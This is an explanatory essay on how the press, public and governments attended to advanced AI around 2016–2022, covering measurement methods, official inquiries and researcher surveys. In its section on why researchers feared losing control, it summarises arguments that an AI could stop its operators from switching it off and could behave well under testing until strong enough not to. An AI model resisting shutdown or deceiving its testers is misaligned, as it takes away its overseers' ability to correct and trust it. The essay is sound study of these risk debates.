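# How much attention advanced AI received from the public, the press and governments in the early 2020s

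## What counts as attention to advanced AI, and how it is measured

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Nobody had built such a system in 2020 or 2021, but some researchers were already warning that people might one day lose control of one. Newspapers, voters and governments did talk about AI in those years, but usually about uses such as facial recognition or driverless cars. Whether they were ignoring advanced AI altogether, or only one kind of concern about it, depends a great deal on what one counts. Counts from the same newspaper archive can be very large or very small and still be correct.

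### The vocabulary

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) credits one family of these methods, deep neural networks, with all the major AI advances of the preceding decade, from speech recognition to game playing. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarize. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known example in 2020, but the technology became familiar to the general public only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

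Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines it slightly more strictly, as a system that can do all or almost all cognitive tasks. Surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks as well as or better than people. The term "general-purpose AI" can mislead because some researchers use it to mean something close to AGI, while Bengio and colleagues use it for products already on sale that can write text or make pictures.

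Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI safety is the broader effort to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, and some surveys use the term even more broadly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

Present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation, come from systems already in use. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) distinguished these from the effects of advanced AI, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022). He listed cybercrime, political manipulation, bias, autonomous weapons and the loss of human jobs as worries about the technology "even in its present state". He treated separately what would follow from success in building machines that quickly learn to do well at anything people can do. An alarming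 article about autonomous weapons may therefore have nothing to do with advanced AI.

### Why some researchers feared losing control, and why others thought it premature

*Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article by Russell from October 2019, argued that advanced AI could be dangerous without turning malicious. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and it looks for the best way to reach it. The objective is always incomplete, because people cannot write down everything they care about. Russell thought social-media algorithms already showed this problem, because they had learned to change what users wanted in order to get more clicks. A far more capable machine could do far more damage. Its operators could not rely on switching it off, because it might stop them in order to reach its objective. Greater intelligence would not correct the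 objective either. Russell cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. A self-driving car, for example, does not start refusing certain addresses as its driving improves.

The field's record supported the skeptics. Mitchell recalled that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and that several carmakers had promised self-driving cars for 2020. Earlier waves of optimism had ended in "AI winters", when funding collapsed. She expected the cycle to continue because the systems of 2021 were brittle. They often reached right answers through statistical shortcuts and then failed on anything unlike their training data. She did not think success at a narrow task was a step toward general intelligence, and quoted the engineer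 Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims that it was to calling the first monkey up a tree progress toward the moon. Other skeptics had different arguments. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, likened worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, saw no reason for machines to preserve themselves unless somebody built in that instinct.

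The two camps disagreed less about dates than this suggests. In his first Reith Lecture in 2021, Russell said that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI", the Scottish newspaper The Herald reported. He then described how, in September 1933, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the hope of drawing power from atoms, nine years before the first reactor ran. Russell argued for starting early because the work would take time, just as nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069.

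LeCun's objection is more fundamental than the one about timing. He argued that AI would seek to preserve itself only if that drive were built in, while Russell replied that self-preservation follows from having almost any goal. Mitchell's argument from history concerns when advanced AI might arrive, so it doesn't settle that dispute. Events have gone against her on timing, as Bengio and colleagues could report by February 2026 that general-purpose systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They found that experts still disagreed widely about loss of control.

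### Attention, concern and preparedness

Attention is how often and how prominently a subject comes up in the news, in answers people give in their own words, and in official business. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Preparedness means having the institutions, staff, powers and plans to deal with a risk.

A community can be very worried about a risk while paying it almost no attention and barely preparing for it. Suppose 80 percent of residents in a town below an old dam tell a pollster they are "very" worried that it might fail. That year, the local paper prints 5,000 stories, only one of them about the dam. The council never puts it on an agenda, no engineer has inspected the spillway, and the town has no siren or evacuation route. The residents answered the pollster honestly, but they have other things to think about. As the political-science site Good Authority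 points out, an issue's importance is always relative because people have limited time and attention.

The three can also diverge in other ways. A flood in the next valley might put the dam on the front page for a month, yet the town might still have no siren. A routine maintenance budget might make everyone safe even if nobody thinks about dams.

The 80 percent measures residents' concern about the dam, while the single news story measures attention to it. It is therefore a mistake to cite the 80 percent as proof that the town pays attention to the dam, or the news story as proof that residents don't care. Both mistakes are easy to make about AI, because the evidence comes from four rather different instruments.

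### Keyword counts

The easiest way to measure attention is to search an archive of news or legislative records for a term and count the hits. A count can cover decades, anyone can repeat it, and it does not depend on what people remember. But the search term may not match the subject. A count of "artificial intelligence" does not show how much attention AGI received, because the term includes everything from spam filters to superintelligence.

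Researchers who study AI news in general use even broader search terms, which suits their purpose. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses forty terms, including "facial recognition", "driverless car", "predictive policing" and "virtual reality". Only one, "general artificial intelligence", clearly refers to a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, so a search using such a list could return many articles but none about advanced AI.

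Narrower search terms can also be ambiguous. In American legislative records, "AGI" usually stands for adjusted gross income, a line on the tax return. "Alignment" is also a term in road engineering and diplomacy. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called "loss of control" "poorly defined to date", and a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under the European Union's code of practice, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it is enough that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Searches can also miss relevant articles, because a columnist can write a whole page about machines outwitting their makers without using any of the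 expected terms.

Raw search results can also overstate coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, searched 18 popular English-language news sites and retrieved 15,539 articles. They removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, and 4,525 in which AI appeared only outside the article's text, such as in the page's code. That left 6,055, of which 5,846 mentioned AI, so the raw count would have overstated the coverage by a factor of more than two. The choice of outlets matters as well. They left out paywalled papers such as the New York Times, on which much of the earlier research had relied heavily. Legislative records have a similar problem, since a simple count gives a thousand-page spending bill with one line on AI the same weight as a bill entirely about AI.

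Even a clean count needs a denominator. Take an invented newspaper that grows over two years:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Articles mentioning AI | 200 | 600 |
| Articles mentioning AGI | 4 | 6 |
| AGI articles as a share of all articles | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| AGI articles as a share of AI articles | 2% | 1% |

The number of articles about AGI rose by half, while their share of all the newspaper's articles stayed flat and their share of its AI articles fell by half. A reader looking for AGI stories would notice the raw count. The share of all articles is the best guide to how much of the newspaper's attention AGI got, and the share of AI articles shows how often its writing about AI concerned AGI. A writer who gives only one of these figures, without naming the denominator, can make it seem that attention rose, stayed flat or fell.

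### Frame analysis

A frame is the angle from which a story presents its subject, such as business opportunity, national rivalry or danger. Frame analysis sorts stories or sentences by frame to try to capture information that a keyword count misses. Done well, it can distinguish an article about AI and hiring bias from one about AI and human extinction.

Researchers do not agree on what a frame is. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study whose frames were clusters of words that tend to occur together. These clusters, such as "AI & Healthcare", are really topics. In their own study, software finds a word such as "warning" in a sentence and labels who is warning and about what. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarizes a third study, which sorted AI news into four narratives, two of which were existential risk and immediate societal risks. Percentages from these three schemes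 therefore cannot be compared directly.

The sentence method counts warnings about AI of any kind. Its inventors' own example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", is classified as a Warning but has nothing to do with losing control of AI. More warnings about AI need not mean more warnings about advanced AI, so Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read samples of the sentences and sort them by theme. Sorting by hand is slow, which is why close readings of AI coverage have often covered fewer than 150 articles, while studies of thousands of articles rely on software that does not go much beyond word frequencies.

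### Prompted polls

A prompted question names the risk and asks for a reaction. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults this way. Respondents were given a short explanation of AI and a definition of high-level machine intelligence, and they rated thirteen challenges that the researchers had chosen. There may be no other way to poll the public about something most people have no word for. Everyone reacts to the same description, and a pollster can measure change by repeating the wording years later.

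Such a poll cannot show whether respondents had ever thought about the subject before they were asked. It measures concern, some of which may have formed only in response to the question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example of how much a prompt can affect answers. After the 2008 election, pollsters asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five options that included the economy, 58 percent chose it, compared with 35 percent of those who had to supply their own answer. Among those given no list, 43 percent named something that was not one of the five options.

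Question wording also affects poll results. In January 2002, 34 percent of Americans wanted President Bush to concentrate on "foreign policy" over domestic policy, but 52 percent did when the pollsters wrote "the war on terrorism" instead. Pew also warns that some people, particularly the less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which matters for polls on advanced AI because nearly everyone is uninformed about it. And when a poll asks respondents to rate risks one by one, they can mark every risk "very important" without choosing among them.

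### Open questions

An open question lets people name the risk themselves. The classic version, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s, is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Nothing in it suggests AI, so a person who answers "AI" already had the subject in mind. This question is the closest pollsters can come to measuring attention, but it often misses concern about slow, global or future threats.

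*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) showed that the wording of the "most important problem" question strongly affects which issues people name. In September 2009, about 900 American adults were randomly assigned to four versions of the question. Under the traditional wording, which asks about the country today, 1 percent named global warming or the environment. The figure was 7 percent for the world today and 14 percent for the world in the future. It reached 25 percent, ahead of every other answer, when the question asked for the most serious problem the world would face "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49 percent under the traditional wording to 10 percent under this one. A telephone survey that November gave much the same result. Advanced AI in 2020 was also a worldwide, future and hypothetical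 threat, so the traditional wording would tend to miss concern about it for the same reasons.

The question also allows only one answer. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, treats an "important problem" as the product of how much a person cares about an issue and how far conditions are from what that person wants. The most important problem is the issue with the largest product. Someone might give advanced AI a weight of 0.3 and a pandemic 0.2, but put the gap between actual and desired conditions at 2 for AI and 9 for the pandemic. The products are 0.6 and 1.8, so this person answers "pandemic" despite caring more about AI. Changing "problem" to "issue" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings, got strikingly similar answers, and concluded that an effective measure of importance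 "remains elusive".

The choice of denominator also matters in surveys. If 10 of 1,000 people name AI and everyone gives one answer, 1 percent of respondents name AI and AI makes up 1 percent of responses. If everyone gives two answers and the same 10 people name AI, the share of respondents stays at 1 percent but the share of responses falls to 0.5 percent.

More people skip open questions than closed ones. Pew Research Center explains in *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* that picking from a list is quicker and easier. Coders then sort the open answers into categories. Yeager and colleagues' table has more than twenty categories, including overpopulation, energy and nuclear weapons, but none for technology, so a fear that machines would take over would have been coded as "Other".

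## Early warnings and official replies, 2014 to 2019

By 2020, newspapers had carried warnings for years that machines might take over. Governments had heard these warnings too, and some had published replies. The replies show whether officials overlooked the warnings or considered them and then turned to other matters.

### The public warnings

Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He defined superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general kinds of thinking (quoted in Wilks 2019). Bostrom argued that a machine able to do AI research as well as people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" might leave the first such system so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. A badly specified goal would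 then be dangerous for the reasons Russell later gave. The machine might also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so testing it while it was weak would prove little. Bostrom concluded that people had to work out how to control such a machine before building it, though he did not claim to know how long they had.

Wilks objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without examining its methods, goals and successes in detail. He remarked that Joseph Weizenbaum had warned people in 1976 about his own chatbot, ELIZA, "but at least he built it first". This is a fair complaint about how little evidence there was in 2014, but it doesn't show which step of Bostrom's argument fails.

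Famous people probably did more than the book to spread the warning. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traced their remarks through the British press. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell and two other scientists, wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Hawking also warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Like Russell, he thought the danger was a machine's competence, not malice. Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and humanity's "biggest existential threat". In December 2015 he and others announced OpenAI, a billion-dollar project to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

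The open letter of January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized it. Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it. They wrote that AI could bring enormous benefits and called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want, but they did not predict extinction. That July, Hawking also signed a separate letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nerlich's account of 2015 includes the weapons letter but not the January one.

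In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Most concerned research practice or values such as privacy and shared prosperity. The last five, on longer-term issues, included avoiding strong assumptions about any upper limit on what AI could do, planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and placing strict controls on systems that improve themselves. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

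These warnings and replies received less press coverage than one might expect. When Nerlich searched a news database in June 2023 for "existential risk" together with AI, she found about 200 articles in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. That is roughly a dozen a year, even including the rush of stories in early 2023. The true number must be higher, because her search will have missed articles that did not use that phrase.

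### The White House, 2016

The Obama administration spent much of 2016 collecting opinions on AI. Its science office held workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written responses to a public request. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI, published a selection of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

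Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scholarly society, told officials that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. He complained that prominent people from other fields had reinforced the idea in the media, but he still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the belief that machines could become sentient, though neither Bostrom's argument nor Russell's depends on that belief. A respondent from Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to build a machine that has no incentive to resist interruption.

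The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, gave the official answer that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It described the warning fairly, including the possibility of human extinction, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

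This is a clever argument, but it depends on today's fixes carrying over to much more capable machines. Some would, and better ways of testing self-driving cars might help with many later systems. But those tests would not show how to stop a machine that has reason to prevent its operators from switching it off. The council's advice to fund longer-term research partly addressed that gap, so it mattered a great deal whether anyone followed it.

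The argument also assumes there is time. In the report's cover letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within twenty years (by 2036). But in the report itself, the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip. The council did warn that such predictions were highly uncertain, so the cover letter's confidence is hard to justify.

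MIRI quoted President Obama as telling Wired that if general intelligence began to develop over three or five decades, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". The council was more careful to make sure that someone would be watching. It recommended that a federal subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials, and it warned that competition between companies might lead to secrecy and make progress harder to track. The sign that researchers most often told officials to look for was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned in one task to others. The council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much more quickly. GPT-3, which could translate and write verse without separate training for either, appeared less than four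 years later.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising", chiefly because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended longer-term research. But Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials had made weak recommendations on transparency because they did not grasp how much AI would change. The technology magazine PCMag ran a story by Mlot (2016) headlined "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots". Obama doubted that many voters were worrying about them. In a remark that the World Economic Forum (2016) reprinted, he said most people were asking whether a machine would take their job.

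### The House of Lords, 2018

Britain held a larger inquiry. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a committee to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Researchers who worked on advanced AI contributed, including Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who sent evidence on behalf of several colleagues.

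In *AI in the UK* (April 2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its inquiry dealt with data monopolies, prejudice in automated decisions, jobs, health care and autonomous weapons.

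The White House had argued that the fears made no difference to policy. The Lords passed over them for the simpler reason that they saw "little to no progress" toward AGI, citing one submission, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. They also said early on that "artificial intelligence" in their report would mean narrow systems, built for specific tasks, unless they stated otherwise. This was a sensible way to keep the inquiry manageable, but it left more general systems largely outside the report's scope.

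In September 2017, eight members of the committee visited DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. They heard that the company aimed to develop the world's first general-purpose learning machine, one that could adapt to any task. According to the minutes, the discussion also made clear that the field was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend what systems might become possible. The company's ambition did not prove progress, but having heard about it directly, the committee might have explained why it gave the possibility of such a machine so little space.

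Many AI researchers complained to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had frightened the public, and some said that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from more immediate risks. They feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times testified that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. The committee advised the government not to intervene in press coverage or promote an entirely positive view of AI, but to build public trust and explain the risks. The government replied to that recommendation in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), promising to work toward "a more constructive narrative around AI".

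The committee proposed that nobody should ever give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018) treated this as the main recommendation and described the proposed code of conduct as a way to reduce the risks of AI outstripping human intelligence. The post did not convey how little weight the peers gave to such risks. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) criticized them for this and mocked the notion that only a fantasist could fear superintelligent machines. Yet Lord Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, called the report "timely and balanced" in the debate that November and said AI was still at the baby stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

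### The European Union's expert group, 2018 and 2019

The European Commission asked 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write AI ethics guidelines. Their December 2018 draft included a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns", such as artificial consciousness and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts thought such developments improbable and distant but potentially very harmful. They said that the passage had been highly controversial among them and that they had not reached agreement on it, and they asked for the public's views.

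The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the passage in a weaker form. The group moved it to a list of examples near the end and put AGI and superintelligence in a footnote, where it noted that many people believed them unrealistic. In the main text, the group pointed out that AI was still specific to particular domains and needed human engineers to define its targets. Because the possible impact was high and the future uncertain, the group called for regular assessments, but it did not assign them to anyone.

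Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, attacked the result in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that month as "ethics washing". He had helped to draft a set of "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI, which included building systems that people could no longer understand or control. By his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing the term, and the red lines became "critical concerns". He conceded that the group's guidelines were the best available anywhere, but accused it of ignoring long-term risks. "Ignoring" is too strong, since the group had named the risk and recommended assessing it. But he was right that the text had lost its force, because a suggestion to reassess the matter does not bind developers as a prohibition on uncontrollable systems would have.

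### The first national strategies

While these bodies deliberated, governments were also drawing up AI strategies, which are a better guide to their priorities than any single inquiry. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey from Stanford.

| Strategy | Year | Announced funding | Main aims |
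|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017 | C$125 million | Skilled workers, research hubs, leadership on AI's ethical and legal implications |
| China | 2017 | None listed | Becoming the main center of AI innovation by 2030 |
| France | 2018 | €1.5 billion up to 2022 | Data policy, research, four strategic sectors including defense |
| Germany | 2018 | €3 billion up to 2025 | Research strength and the value of its industries |
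| United Kingdom | 2018 | £950 million | Innovation, jobs, infrastructure |
| South Korea | 2019 | 2.2 trillion won | AI use by business, simpler regulation, new chips |

These strategies were plans for winning a share of a new industry, though many also addressed ethics. India's covered bias and privacy, China's covered ethical norms and national security, and the American initiative of 2019 called for technical standards for safe development. The AI Index summarized fourteen of the strategies from 2017 to 2019 in some detail, and none of the summaries mentions AGI or loss of control. The full documents may mention these subjects, but a summary is unlikely to leave out a main aim.

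The AI Index defined a strategy as a document meant to support AI's development while maximizing its benefits to society, so the strategies on its list could be expected to emphasize growth. The list shows how many governments thought such a document worth writing. Official attention to AI in general was rising quickly, but very little of it went to advanced AI.

### What newspapers were printing

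Some individual stories supported the researchers' complaint to the Lords about killer robots in the press, but counts of the coverage as a whole did not. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) collected articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and were published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Well over half came from The New York Times. Three trained graduate students classified a sample of 399 articles by topic, risks, benefits and frame.

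Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, and science and technology of 96. Only 34, or about 9 percent, were mainly about "threats", a category that is itself wider than advanced AI. A business story might still mention superintelligence in passing, and the students recorded secondary topics separately. Threats reached a new high in 2018, but ethics grew more, from 8 percent of articles in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018 when secondary topics are included.

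Nearly half of the articles mentioned at least one risk, and slightly more than half mentioned a benefit. Reporters were fairly specific about lost jobs, privacy and misuse, but vaguer about runaway machines and threats to human existence. A reader could have learned from these papers that some people feared extinction without learning why. People from business appeared as sources in 65 percent of the articles, and scientists in 29 percent.

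J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found a similar pattern when they studied British coverage in 2018. The institute's director summarized their results in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). Nearly 60 percent of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry provided 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as academia. The British press was also already describing something like AGI, mostly as a promise, since Brennen's team noticed that journalists tended to present AI as a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies able to solve nearly any problem.

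By April 2019 American officials, British peers and the EU's experts had all considered the warning, so the low level of attention in 2020 and 2021 cannot be explained by governments never having heard it. None of these groups had shown that a highly capable machine would stay under control. They had mostly set the warning aside because they thought such a machine was far off or could not agree that it was possible. Whether that judgment was reasonable depends partly on what AI researchers believed at the time.

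## What AI researchers believed, 2016 to 2022

Most AI researchers agreed with the officials that advanced AI was decades away, but many thought it could end in catastrophe. By 2022, more than two thirds wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2016, though, most said that work on the central danger was, for the time being, less valuable than work on other problems in the field. Writers can quote these surveys as evidence that experts were worried or that they weren't, so the wording of each question matters.

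### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. They ran the poll because some people feared such machines while others dismissed them as science fiction. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years of such machines.

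For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2016 who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10 percent chance that they would within nine. Respondents also estimated how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. The median probabilities were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 percent for "good", 10 percent for "bad" and 5 percent for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

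*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed authors from the same two conferences in September and October 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the forecasts from that survey, based on the answers of 296 researchers. It used a definition that was easier to meet, under which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), run by some of the 2016 team, put almost exactly the 2016 questions to a new group of authors between June and August 2022.

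| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) |
| Year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level or human-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2059 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Wanted AI safety research to have more priority | 48% | 68% | 69% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. That steadiness is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because answers varied with the wording of the question and with who was asked. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The answers should have been about the same as for high-level machine intelligence, since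 machines that can do every task can do every job, but the 50 percent point was much later, at 122 years. People also gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent than when asked for the chance by a given year. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, against 74 for those from North America.

Zhang and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019 researchers brought forward their forecasts for some specific skills, apparently in response to recent progress, but left their forecast for human-level machine intelligence unchanged. The expected date of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and that of a strong performance in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Across respondents, forecasts for specific skills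 showed no significant correlation with forecasts for human-level machine intelligence.

The 2016 group expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone around 2050. By early 2026, general-purpose systems had already reached gold-medal level on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school students. A government that relied on experts' forecasts in 2016 would therefore have been badly misled about mathematics.

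The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2022, but relatively few respondents gave an answer close to that. A quarter put the chance at zero, and 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more. The mean was 14 percent, up from 9 percent in 2016. AI Impacts also asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median was 5 percent. Another group answered the same question about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that chance may have played a part, because each group had only about 150 people, and that a more detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one. The answers are good evidence that many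 researchers took the risk seriously, but they are not a reliable estimate of how large it was.

About four in five of the people contacted never replied. Grace and colleagues did not mention the subject in their invitation, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. Their respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents (2,741 on average against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected high-level machine intelligence, which suggests that these differences did not skew the forecast dates, though they may have skewed other answers. Respondents to the 2019 survey also had less distinguished publication records than non-respondents, and more of them worked in universities.

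Critics have also pointed to the surveys' funding. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspected that the questions on existential risk reflected the views of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded campaigns about AI's existential risks. AI Impacts had received money from one of the movement's funds. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. The same objection applies to the 2016 survey, which Bostrom inspired and his institute helped to fund. This is a reason to read the questions closely, and the teams published them. Respondents who thought extinction absurd could give it a probability of zero, and a quarter of respondents gave that answer in 2022.

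### An important problem, but not yet an urgent one

These surveys included questions about Russell's argument, which respondents read in an excerpt. He argued that when a machine optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A machine told to make a factory fast and cheap, for example, might let injuries or noise reach intolerable levels because its objective includes neither.

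In 2016, 70 percent agreed that the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent placed it among the most important in the field. When Grace and colleagues then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63 percent said it was less valuable or much less valuable, and about 8 percent said it was more valuable. Many researchers must therefore have thought the problem was real but could wait, which is close to the position the White House took that October.

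By 2022, the share who saw at least a moderately important problem had risen to 82 percent, and 21 percent now put it among the most important in the field. Only 40 percent still said that work on it was less valuable than other work, while 27 percent said it was more valuable. AI Impacts stopped accepting answers on August 3, nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT, so public excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain the shift. The 2019 team did not publish answers to these questions, so it is unclear how much of the change had happened by 2020.

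In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents said AI safety research deserved more priority, but they weren't necessarily worried about advanced AI. The survey defined safety research as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", so someone who merely wanted an image classifier to cope with bad weather could agree. The 2016 survey had used a narrower definition that gave research on long-term existential risks as an example, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the new wording might account for some of the increase. The 2022 survey went back to the 2016 definition and got 69 percent, so support did grow between 2016 and 2022.

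Another result from 2019 suggests that AI researchers were no more concerned about AI safety than the American public was. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen issues carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave 2.35 to making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which ranked tenth, below criminal-justice bias (2.59), self-driving cars (2.58) and privacy (2.55). American adults answering a similar question in 2018 had given it 2.55.

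Part of that gap on alignment reflects the public's higher ratings overall. The public rated nearly every issue at about 2.5, and its average for the thirteen issues was 0.15 higher than the researchers'. About 40 percent of that difference came from one item, competition between the United States and China, which the researchers thought much less important. Without it, the public's average was still about 0.1 higher, which accounts for roughly half of the difference on alignment. The ten-year limit also matters, since people who expected human-level machines around 2060 had little reason to worry about controlling them by 2029. But even allowing for all this, researchers did not rate alignment as more pressing than the public did. They were more worried than the public about critical failures of AI systems, such as a regional power outage lasting several days, which are closer to ordinary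 engineering problems.

### What language researchers believed about one another

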